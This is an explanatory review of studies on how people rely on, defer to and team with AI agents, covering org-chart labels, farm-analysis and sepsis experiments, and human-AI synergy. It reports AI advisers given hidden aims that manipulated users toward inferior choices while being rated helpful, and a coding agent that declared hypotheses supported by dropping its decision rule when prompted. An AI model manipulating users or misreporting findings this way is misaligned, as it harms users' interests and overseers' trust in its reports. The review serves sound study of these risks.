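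The comparison with the human Alex supports the finding less than it first appears to. Wiles and colleagues reran their analysis with the human employee as the reference group and again found a difference of −0.084, but this is the same regression written another way. Both versions assume that working at a company with agents on the chart affects reviews of a tool's work and a human's work equally, so they must give the same figure. Their separate estimates for the subgroup are more informative. Compared with the tool group, F1 was about 0.05 higher for the human employee's drafts and 0.07 lower for the AI employee's. The gap is a rough estimate because each group was so small, but it suggests that the word "employee" alone did not make managers careless.

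The team marked its March 2026 draft as preliminary and has since revised it at least twice. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version in which the subgroup's error detection fell by about 16%, and Heil cites 17% from a version available in November. The result stayed similar across revisions, but these versions use data from the same managers, so they do not replicate it. A stronger test would recruit several hundred managers from companies that have agents on their org chart and specify that comparison as the main one in advance.

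### More trust or less responsibility?

In the subgroup, managers caught fewer errors and asked for more outside review. Greater trust could explain the first change but not the second. Wiles prefers the explanation based on responsibility and told HCAMag that managers act as though "it's already not my job." In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes a manager interviewed for the same project whose company has an agent named Kevin. When there are errors, the manager's colleagues ask why Kevin made a mistake.

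The shift in accountability fits this explanation, but managers reported it after they had finished reviewing. A manager who knows she reviewed poorly has a reason to place the blame elsewhere, so weaker checking may have caused some of the shift. The experiment also did not directly measure how much managers trusted ALEX-3's work. Their confidence in signing off the documents did not change significantly.

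Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, called the extra review requests "passing the buck" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. That may be too harsh, because the ticket rule rewarded people for admitting that they had missed most of the errors, and managers in the subgroup who reviewed ALEX-3's work had missed about 70% of them on average. Wiles and colleagues also calculated how often managers made the choice that fitted their own performance, and the AI employee label raised this rate by about 17 percentage points in the subgroup. Many of these managers seem to have asked for help when they needed it, even though they checked less well.

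A second reviewer could even make up for the weaker checking. Suppose that whoever does the second review catches a share r of the errors that remain, and that managers ask for review equally often whether they missed many errors or few. The total share of errors caught in the subgroup would then be

AI tool: 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × r

AI employee: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × r

A second reviewer would make the totals equal if r were about 0.37, which is how well the managers in the tool group did. This would take more of the employees' time. The second review might also catch fewer errors than expected, because the errors that one person misses are often the hard ones and the second person may assume that the first has done the work. Working in pairs did not help in Skitka's flight task. Wiles and colleagues did not run a second review, so they can't say how good the final documents would have been.

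### Human-like agents and their mistakes

The managers in this experiment never spoke with ALEX-3 or saw it make errors. An agent with a face or a conversational manner gives people more to respond to, and some earlier studies tracked how people reacted as the machine made errors.

In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues had people take advice from a computer, an avatar or a human while the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents broke down less easily, especially when people were more uncertain. When the agents tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

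Resilient trust is useful when an otherwise good agent makes a single mistake, because it stops people from abandoning sound advice. But here the advice really was getting worse, so trust that held up no longer matched the quality of the advice. If an update made Penny worse at handling tax, Penny's manager would be in the same position, and a friendly apology after each error could make her slower to notice.

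*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) measured behaviour rather than attitudes. Participants first followed a robot to a meeting room, and the robot guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly. In further small tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the safe door they had come in through.

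The robot looked like a machine on wheels, so a human appearance can't explain this. Its role may have mattered more, since it presented itself as an emergency guide and people in an unfamiliar building could reasonably suppose that such a robot knew about exits they did not. The study didn't test the robot without that role, so it can't show how much the role contributed. People also have much less time to think when there is smoke and an alarm than when they are working on a budget.

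Scott-Sharoni at Georgia Tech found that people preferred human-like agents but complied more with robotic ones, which is evidence against the idea that a more human manner always makes people more obedient. People may take a machine-like manner as a sign of precision, or they may feel freer to argue with a human-like agent. A company that asks employees which agent personality they like may therefore learn little about which one they would follow. More compliance does not by itself mean more over-reliance.

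### Liking the idea of an AI employee

The organisation-chart experiment also changed attitudes more than checking. Across all 813 managers, 58% of the tool group said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and reading about ALEX-3 raised this share by 11 percentage points. The story left managers' error-catching essentially unchanged and did not make them keener to adopt AI, although about 89% of the tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase.

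Some of the reported effects on morale come from a survey question about leadership rather than from the experiment. Rogelberg writes that people in the AI employee group were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In the draft paper, however, the experimental label had no significant effect on job insecurity. In the survey, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate reported more worry and less trust. They were also more optimistic about AI, and the survey can't show whether the leaders' message caused any of these feelings.

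Managers also did not give ALEX-3, the AI employee, the standing of a human subordinate. In the tool group, 43% favoured letting an assistant like theirs make at least some decisions alone. The share was 23 points higher for the human Alex, but the 6-point increase for ALEX-3 was not significant. Managers were also more willing to coach the human than the tool, but not clearly more willing to coach ALEX-3 than the tool. If people simply applied workplace norms to anything with a name and a job, ALEX-3 should have received more authority and more coaching than the tool.

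A job title alone therefore seems to make people more comfortable with an agent without changing how they check its work. When the company has made the title official, people may check less because it changes who seems responsible. For Penny's manager, the entry on the organisation chart could matter more than the name in the chat channel, and a human-like apology could matter most after the tax error is discovered.

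## How experts adopt an agent's preferences when no answer is simply right

If Penny recommends spending the last £20,000 of the budget on leadership courses rather than language lessons and the manager agrees, the manager has not missed an error, because a sensible colleague could defend either choice. The usual reliance scores can't be calculated for decisions like this because they require a right answer.

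Her agreement doesn't show that Penny influenced her either, since she may have preferred leadership courses all along. Randomising the agent's advice solves both problems. If many managers face the same choice and a coin flip sets which option each manager's agent favours, the effect of the agent's preference is

effect = share choosing leadership when the agent favours leadership − share choosing leadership when the agent favours languages

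An effect of zero means the agent's preference makes no difference overall, and an effect of 100 percentage points means it determines every decision. The method measures deferral but can't show whether deferring was a mistake.

### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) used this method with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment caused. The analysts worked with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the company that ran the study. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says the study was meant to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

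The analysts had data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. It set a threshold of a 3% to 4% gain in productivity but did not define productivity, so each analyst had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these choices and their options. The agreement rates in the last column come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article about the trial.

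| Decision | One option | The other option | Chose what the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| Comparison | How enrolled farms changed over time, relative to the others | How enrolled farms differ from the others, after statistical adjustment | 82% |
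| Coverage | Enrolled farms | All member farms | 81% |

These seemingly technical choices can decide the result. Suppose the advisers persuade farms to buy more fertiliser, and yield per hectare rises by 6% while yield per pound spent rises by 1%. An evaluator who uses yield per hectare would favour extending the service, while one who uses yield per pound spent would favour ending it, although both calculations are correct.

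For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise the matter and make the best honest case for its side. It was not allowed to falsify data, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that none of the analysts suspected that anyone had set the agent's position in advance. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

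On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. The agent's preference had an effect of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

### How 72 points becomes 86% agreement

The two figures describe the same result. If the coin favours options A and B equally often,

agreement = ½ × share choosing A when the agent favours A + ½ × share choosing B when the agent favours B

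Everyone who doesn't choose A chooses B, so this simplifies to

agreement = ½ + ½ × effect = 0.50 + 0.36 = 0.86

The formula is easier to interpret with an example of 100 decisions, assuming that nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the agent suggests. In 72 of them, the analyst picks whichever option the agent favours. In the other 28, the analyst would pick the same option either way, and the coin matches that option in about 14. The analyst therefore agrees with the agent in about 86 cases, but the agent determines the choice in only 72, so the headline figure of 86% somewhat overstates its influence.

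The same conversion gives effects of 84 points for the outcome, 80 for the weighting, 64 for the comparison and 62 for the coverage. The agent influenced the choice of statistical method less than the choice of productivity measure, perhaps because the analysts knew more about statistics than about farming.

### Persuasion, indifference or deferral

The agent may have persuaded the analysts with the reasons it gave. When participants later explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of those reasons. But the coin flip didn't change the merits of the options, so an analyst who had fully weighed both cases should usually have reached the same conclusion with either agent. Cornelißen reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. If the agent did persuade the analysts, that depended on their hearing only one side.

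The repeated arguments are also weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem. Someone who accepted a suggestion without thinking and then had to explain her choice in a questionnaire would probably give the only reasons she had heard.

Analysts' indifference explains part of the result. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had no view at that point. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. When two options are equally defensible, accepting the agent's suggestion saves time and isn't an error, as when Penny's manager lets Penny choose the font.

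However, the farm decisions affected whether analysts recommended extending or discontinuing the service. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who was indifferent between two measures of productivity could also have asked the agent to calculate both and told the board if they led to different conclusions.

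Some of the analysts clearly weren't indifferent, because in 38 cases, according to 新智元, they had stated a preference before the agent did. They changed their minds in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and in 6% of those where it agreed. With the cases split nearly evenly, that is about 12 switches in 20 cases and one in 18. The paper reports an effect of 53 points (p < 0.001). One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan before giving it to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

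A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that having a view helped analysts resist the agent's preference, but not very much. Analysts who had taken a side ended up with the agent's option in about 29 of 38 cases, or 76%. The overall rate of 86% across 200 decisions implies a rate of about 88% in the other 162. The corresponding effects are about 53 and 77 points, respectively. Analysts chose whether to state a view early, so the difference may reflect who they were, and some of the views they gave up were probably tentative.

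Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. The most plausible explanation is a mixture, in which most analysts had not formed a view and the agent gave them one along with its reasons. An experiment could separate these explanations by having some agents state a preference without arguing for it. If the effect stayed near 72 points, the quality of the arguments could not explain it.

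### Expertise and the group without an agent

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Cornelißen notes that almost a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less.

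Expertise seems to help more when some solutions are invalid. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. People who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. An expert who examines a defensible choice this way will find nothing wrong with it, so her skill at spotting errors won't lead her to question it.

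The farm study also included 11 analysts who worked without the agent. Six of them (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it (6%). Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. But 新智元 reports that these 11 chose to work without AI, so the comparison was not randomised, and the groups may have differed in programming skill, motivation or how they usually work. The results are consistent with a large benefit from the agent, but they can't establish one.

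One possible reason for the deference is that an analyst who sees the agent write sound code in minutes gives its opinion about farm weighting the same credit, even though skill at coding is little evidence that it knows which farms the board cares about. Lee and See would call this a lack of functional specificity, meaning that trust earned on one function spreads to another.

### A recommendation that feels like one's own

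The agent also argued for a randomly assigned side on the final recommendation, but had less influence there. According to 新智元, 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. The paper reports an effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The effect on how often analysts recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110).

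One explanation is that the board's threshold left little to decide once the analyst had an estimate, since a result of 6% pointed to extending the service and 1% to ending it. The agent had already influenced the recommendation through the four earlier choices, so a reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the estimate would have found nothing wrong. The sample was also too small to rule out a substantial direct effect.

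Afterwards, the analysts accurately recalled most of their choices. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their explanations. Self-rated confidence averaged 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once.

The 15% figure does not mean that the others were hiding anything, because the questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and people normally answer that with their reasons rather than how they came to them. A doctor who learned an argument from a colleague may not mention the colleague either. Their feeling that the recommendation was their own was also partly accurate, since they had accepted each step and would have to defend the result.

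A board reading those explanations would still have taken them for an independent judgement. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Even before AI, experts had trouble reporting what influenced their judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated prices in property listings influenced estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

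### Advice that leads doctors to a third option

The farm analysts had two options at each step, so they chose either the agent's option or the other one. When people have more options, advice can also move them to one that the AI never proposed.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied this in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and how heavily to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In the records of 6,928 patients, an AI system's recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall than the original doctors' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

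The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, all but one with AI advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance, so the physicians' choices could be scored. The cases still left plenty of room for disagreement. Without advice, the physicians between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

| Advice shown | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
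|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077), and it was significantly better than the list of options to avoid. Physicians who saw the single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, but the fairer comparison is with a physician who ignored it, who would have scored about 47%.

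The stronger evidence of indirect influence comes from which treatments physicians chose. Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and counted how often physicians picked a treatment next to the recommended one. With advice, this rate rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise alone was not significant, but the difference between the rise and the fall was. When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring treatments were also much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

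Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". A study that recorded only whether physicians accepted the AI's advice would have counted every neighbouring treatment as a rejection. Several physicians wrote that the advice made them reconsider the case, and one felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

The physicians also deferred to the AI. They chose exactly the treatment it recommended in 26.8% of cases, up from 8.0% without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. When the AI listed a good treatment among those to avoid, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

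The physicians were still much more independent than the farm analysts. They were working in their own field, and the AI gave them a recommendation rather than an argument. They also had nothing to redo if they disagreed, whereas the analysts were deciding while the agent was partway through the work. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

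The farm agent argued honestly for a side chosen by a coin toss, but Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues tested advisers that worked against the user's interests. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their experiment on 14 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants rated their options for ordinary financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. They then talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

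Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. One adviser was neutral. Another had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other two inferior options and none for the best. A third had the same aim and was also given a set of established influence tactics.

The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied people's odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise prefer an inferior option, multiplying the odds by five would raise that share to 56%. The measured shifts reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

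People's impressions of the adviser gave little warning.

| Adviser | Called it helpful: financial decisions | Called it helpful: emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

In the emotional decisions, people found the adviser with a hidden aim almost exactly as helpful as the neutral one, though some said, unprompted, that they had noticed possible ulterior motives. The size of the shifts may differ in real purchases or work, because the decisions were hypothetical and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles, which a workplace agent might not have.

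These decisions had a best option, so following the adviser counts as over-reliance, while the farm analysts made choices they could defend. But in both experiments an agent changed people's decisions without obviously pressuring them. If a supplier influenced Penny's ranking of training courses, the manager's satisfaction with Penny's advice would be a poor way to detect it.

### Whether shared preferences make analyses more uniform

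The coin flips randomised the agents' preferences across analysts, which spread the agents' influence evenly across both options. Ordinary agents' preferences aren't randomised. Cornelißen reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs of the farm analysis. Analysts who follow such an agent will tend to make the same choices as each other.

Suppose that two analysts working alone are equally likely to pick either option on each of the four decisions. The chance that they make all four choices identically is (½)⁴, or about 6%. If both use agents with the same preferences and follow each one 86% of the time, they agree on any one decision with probability

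0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

and on all four with probability 0.76⁴, or about 33%. This assumes that the decisions are independent and that unaided analysts split evenly, which real analysts may not. It still shows how agreement between two teams could become weaker evidence that they are right. IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus, including in research on whether AI systems are safe.

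The best evidence against this concern comes from Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. An earlier project had given 73 human research teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times without human help. Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams'. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, nearly three times as many as Codex. Both agents' estimates mostly resembled those of the human teams, and the most common result in all three groups was no clear effect.

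The agents' results were somewhat less varied than those of human teams. In a sample of 20 human teams, 19.4% of models gave a significant positive result and 22.1% a significant negative one, compared with 3.8% and 19.3% of Claude Code's models. On an index that combined several policy questions, both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction, apparently because the agents built the index from a more uniform set of questions. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, while Claude Code used each in 70% of its runs.

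The two studies are compatible because their tasks differed. The immigration task let an agent try dozens of models, which it can do in every run and still have a favourite. The farm task required one choice at each step, so a favourite mattered. Many workplace tasks are closer to the farm task. The manager wants one budget, and Penny will probably build it the same way for every department.

Agents' preferences aren't entirely fixed, however. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that the framing of a task shifted agents' analytical choices when the prompt left them discretion. The results suggest that stating exactly what to estimate may reduce this effect. In the immigration study, prompting the agents to adopt an anti-immigration researcher's expectations changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. But explicitly telling Claude Code to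 look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although its estimates barely changed. It reached the new conclusions largely by leaving out the rule for deciding what the estimates meant.

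## Whether people and agents do better together than apart

When an agent can do a job alone, as the coding agents did in the immigration study, researchers need to compare people working with the agent against the agent alone, as well as against people alone, because the agent might do best without them.

A study can compare the team with the person alone, with the agent alone, or with whichever of the two does better. Researchers call it augmentation when the team does better than the person alone, and synergy when the team does better than both the person alone and the agent alone. In the hypothetical test on 100 supplier quotes, the manager's rise from 70 right answers to 80 was augmentation but not synergy, because Penny alone also got 80.

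### How a team can beat the person and lose to the agent

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did several tasks with an AI. The AI was equally accurate on each task, but two of the tasks had very different results.

| Accuracy | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
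| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the team was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. On the birds, the team was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

The hotel team lost accuracy when the person and the AI disagreed, according to a rough calculation that assumes their errors are independent and that people keep any answer they share with the AI. In 100 reviews, both would be right in 40, only the AI in 33 and only the person in 15. The team scored 69, so it must have settled 29 of the 48 disagreements correctly. Following the AI every time would have settled 33 correctly, and following it in a random three-quarters of the disagreements would have settled about 29. People were apparently almost no better than chance at choosing when to overrule the AI. Someone who always knew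 which of the two was right would have scored 88.

In the bird task, exactly one of the person and the AI is right in 36 of 100 cases, and the team answered about 31 of those correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different kinds of scores, they expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

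g = (team's average − comparison's average) ÷ standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 puts the average person with AI ahead of 69% of people without it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they use AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers, and they update the results as new studies appear.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
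|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers, all on generative AI |
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, yet both found that, on average, people do better with AI than alone, but the team does worse than the better of the two working alone. The 95% confidence intervals for all four average effects exclude zero.

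The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, teams did worse than their better member alone when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), but better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain for creation tasks rested on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. Teams outperformed both members when the person was stronger (+0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

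These two patterns may be related. In the 2026 data, AI alone clearly outscored people alone on decision tasks, but the two scored about the same on creation tasks. If that was also true of the earlier experiments, part of the apparent advantage of creation tasks came from how people and AI compared when each worked alone, rather than from the type of task.

Comparing the team with its better member is also somewhat biased against the team. Researchers use the same noisy results to pick the better member and to score it, so that score includes some luck, which matters most when the person and the AI perform about equally well. In the update, only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The others can show augmentation, meaning that the person did better with the AI than without it, but not whether the person was needed. Removing eight outliers shrank the team's shortfall from −0.35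 to −0.20.

The update included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models it covers are older than those companies now use. Better models will probably increase augmentation. They will also outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks teams have tended to do worse than the AI alone.

Giving people and AI separate parts of a task may help. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, too few to show a clear gain. In the update, teams with some division of labour did better on both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031). But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents ran the review, and the checks on them were also small. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from another company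 agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers.

Synergy isn't always the right goal. If a company needs a person to approve a budget for legal reasons, the practical question is how much the agent improves that person's work.

### Working in the same document

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested an agent that worked in the same document as its partner. They gave 2,234 people in the US 40 minutes to create online advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and randomly paired each person with either another participant or an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could see the workspace, chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Participants learned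 only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an agent, although 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

People with an agent submitted about 5.8 advertisements each, compared with 3.9 per person in human pairs, an increase of 50%. But a human pair produced about 7.6 in total, so the agent made up for only part of a second person's output. Independent raters scored the text from teams with an agent 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower, though the image result may not hold for newer models. Teams with an agent also wrote texts that were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ detectably in how often people clicked on them or in the cost per click.

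The agent changed how people worked more than it changed these results. People with an agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. The share of messages about the task rose by 9 percentage points, and the share of social and emotional messages fell by 11 points. Agents did 58% of the writing, while partners in human pairs necessarily average 50%, because each person is the other's partner. The 58% is approximate because Ju and Aral attributed any insertion of more than ten characters at once to the agent, which would include text that a person pasted. After people praised the agent's work, they let it do more of the writing.

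These results don't measure over-reliance, because the agent's work contained no seeded errors and people who left the text to an agent that writes well may have been delegating sensibly. People who delegated more got better ratings for text, but not clearly for images. They chose how much to delegate, so other differences between them could explain this. The experiment also didn't test people alone or agents alone, so it can't show augmentation or synergy.

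In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day in 2024 developing product ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, and half of each group could use a chatbot built on GPT-4. Experts who did not know which group had written a proposal rated its quality. The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI.

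| | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, and pairs with AI did not do clearly better on average than one person with AI. But about 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those from people working alone without AI.

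In the same study, people with AI may have been worse at judging their own ideas. Everyone first listed five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% expected by chance. The ideas that people with AI chose were still better, because AI had improved the whole list. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when AI had helped to write them.

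Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposal, but this doesn't establish whether they over-relied on it. Participants with AI were less confident that their proposal would rank in the top tenth, whereas in Shaw and Nave's experiment, access to a chatbot raised confidence. The study had no proposals written by AI alone, so it can't show how much the professionals added.

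### Preferring the partner that scores less

Two studies suggest that asking employees which agent they like is a poor way for companies to find out which human-agent teams work best. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) analysed the 1,258 sessions in which people worked with an agent whose hidden instructions gave it a random personality. The three worst combinations, including an extraverted person with a conscientious agent, lowered the quality of the teams' advertisements by 0.26 to 0.39 standard deviations. But no combination significantly affected how people rated the teamwork.

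Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, measured performance and preference directly. Their 287 participants played a computer game in which a person and an agent collected points by catching moving targets. Only one of them could catch each target. Each participant tried two of five agents and chose a favourite, once with many targets on the screen and once with few, in varying order.

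One agent, called Ignorant, planned the best route for itself, ignoring what the person was chasing. Omit planned the same way but left alone any target the person was about to catch. Bottom-Feeder did the same as Omit but went for the least valuable targets first.

When targets were scarce, teams had the highest combined score with the Ignorant agent, closely followed by Omit. But people's own scores were lowest with Ignorant, and they chose it in only 20% of comparisons, compared with 67% for Bottom-Feeder and 65% for Omit. Many preferred Bottom-Feeder, which left them the valuable targets, even though the team scored lower with it.

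Neither the person's score nor the agent's score predicted these choices well. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own and minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that caught targets the person was already chasing. People's ratings of the experience, such as whether the agent felt like part of a team, predicted more than 80% of choices, compared with 62% for the objective measures.

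Participants received $5 whatever they scored, so they lost no money by choosing a pleasant partner over a productive one. People with a bonus at stake might choose differently. Omit was nearly as productive as Ignorant and far more popular, which suggests that a company may not have to sacrifice much productivity to give people a partner they like. At work, Penny could follow Omit's rule by leaving alone any budget line that the manager has started to edit.

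### What happens to unaided skill

When an agent takes the most valuable targets, people get less practice at handling them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem when people have to take over from a machine. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a reliable process may perform like a beginner. Operators are also likely to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors will not have had the chance to learn.

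Recent experiments have found that even brief use of AI can affect what people do without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues had people solve fraction problems, some with an assistant built on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems, while people who had never had it solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI and kept weak participants in the other group whom the assistant had helped.

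A second experiment, with 585 people analyzed, instead excluded participants based on a test before the task. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. It was largest among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarifications. These groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect their motivation. A session of about 15 minutes also can't show that anyone lost a lasting skill. People may have done worse after losing their assistant because they had missed out on practice or didn't feel like trying.

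Longer studies of learning give mixed results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their performance in practice by 48%, but in an exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had never had access. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version of the AI tutor that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI learned more in the same amount of time and still had an advantage in an unaided test a week later. The same paper cites a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, perhaps because the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from a draft.

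The best evidence on whether using AI weakens skills people already have comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so changes in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

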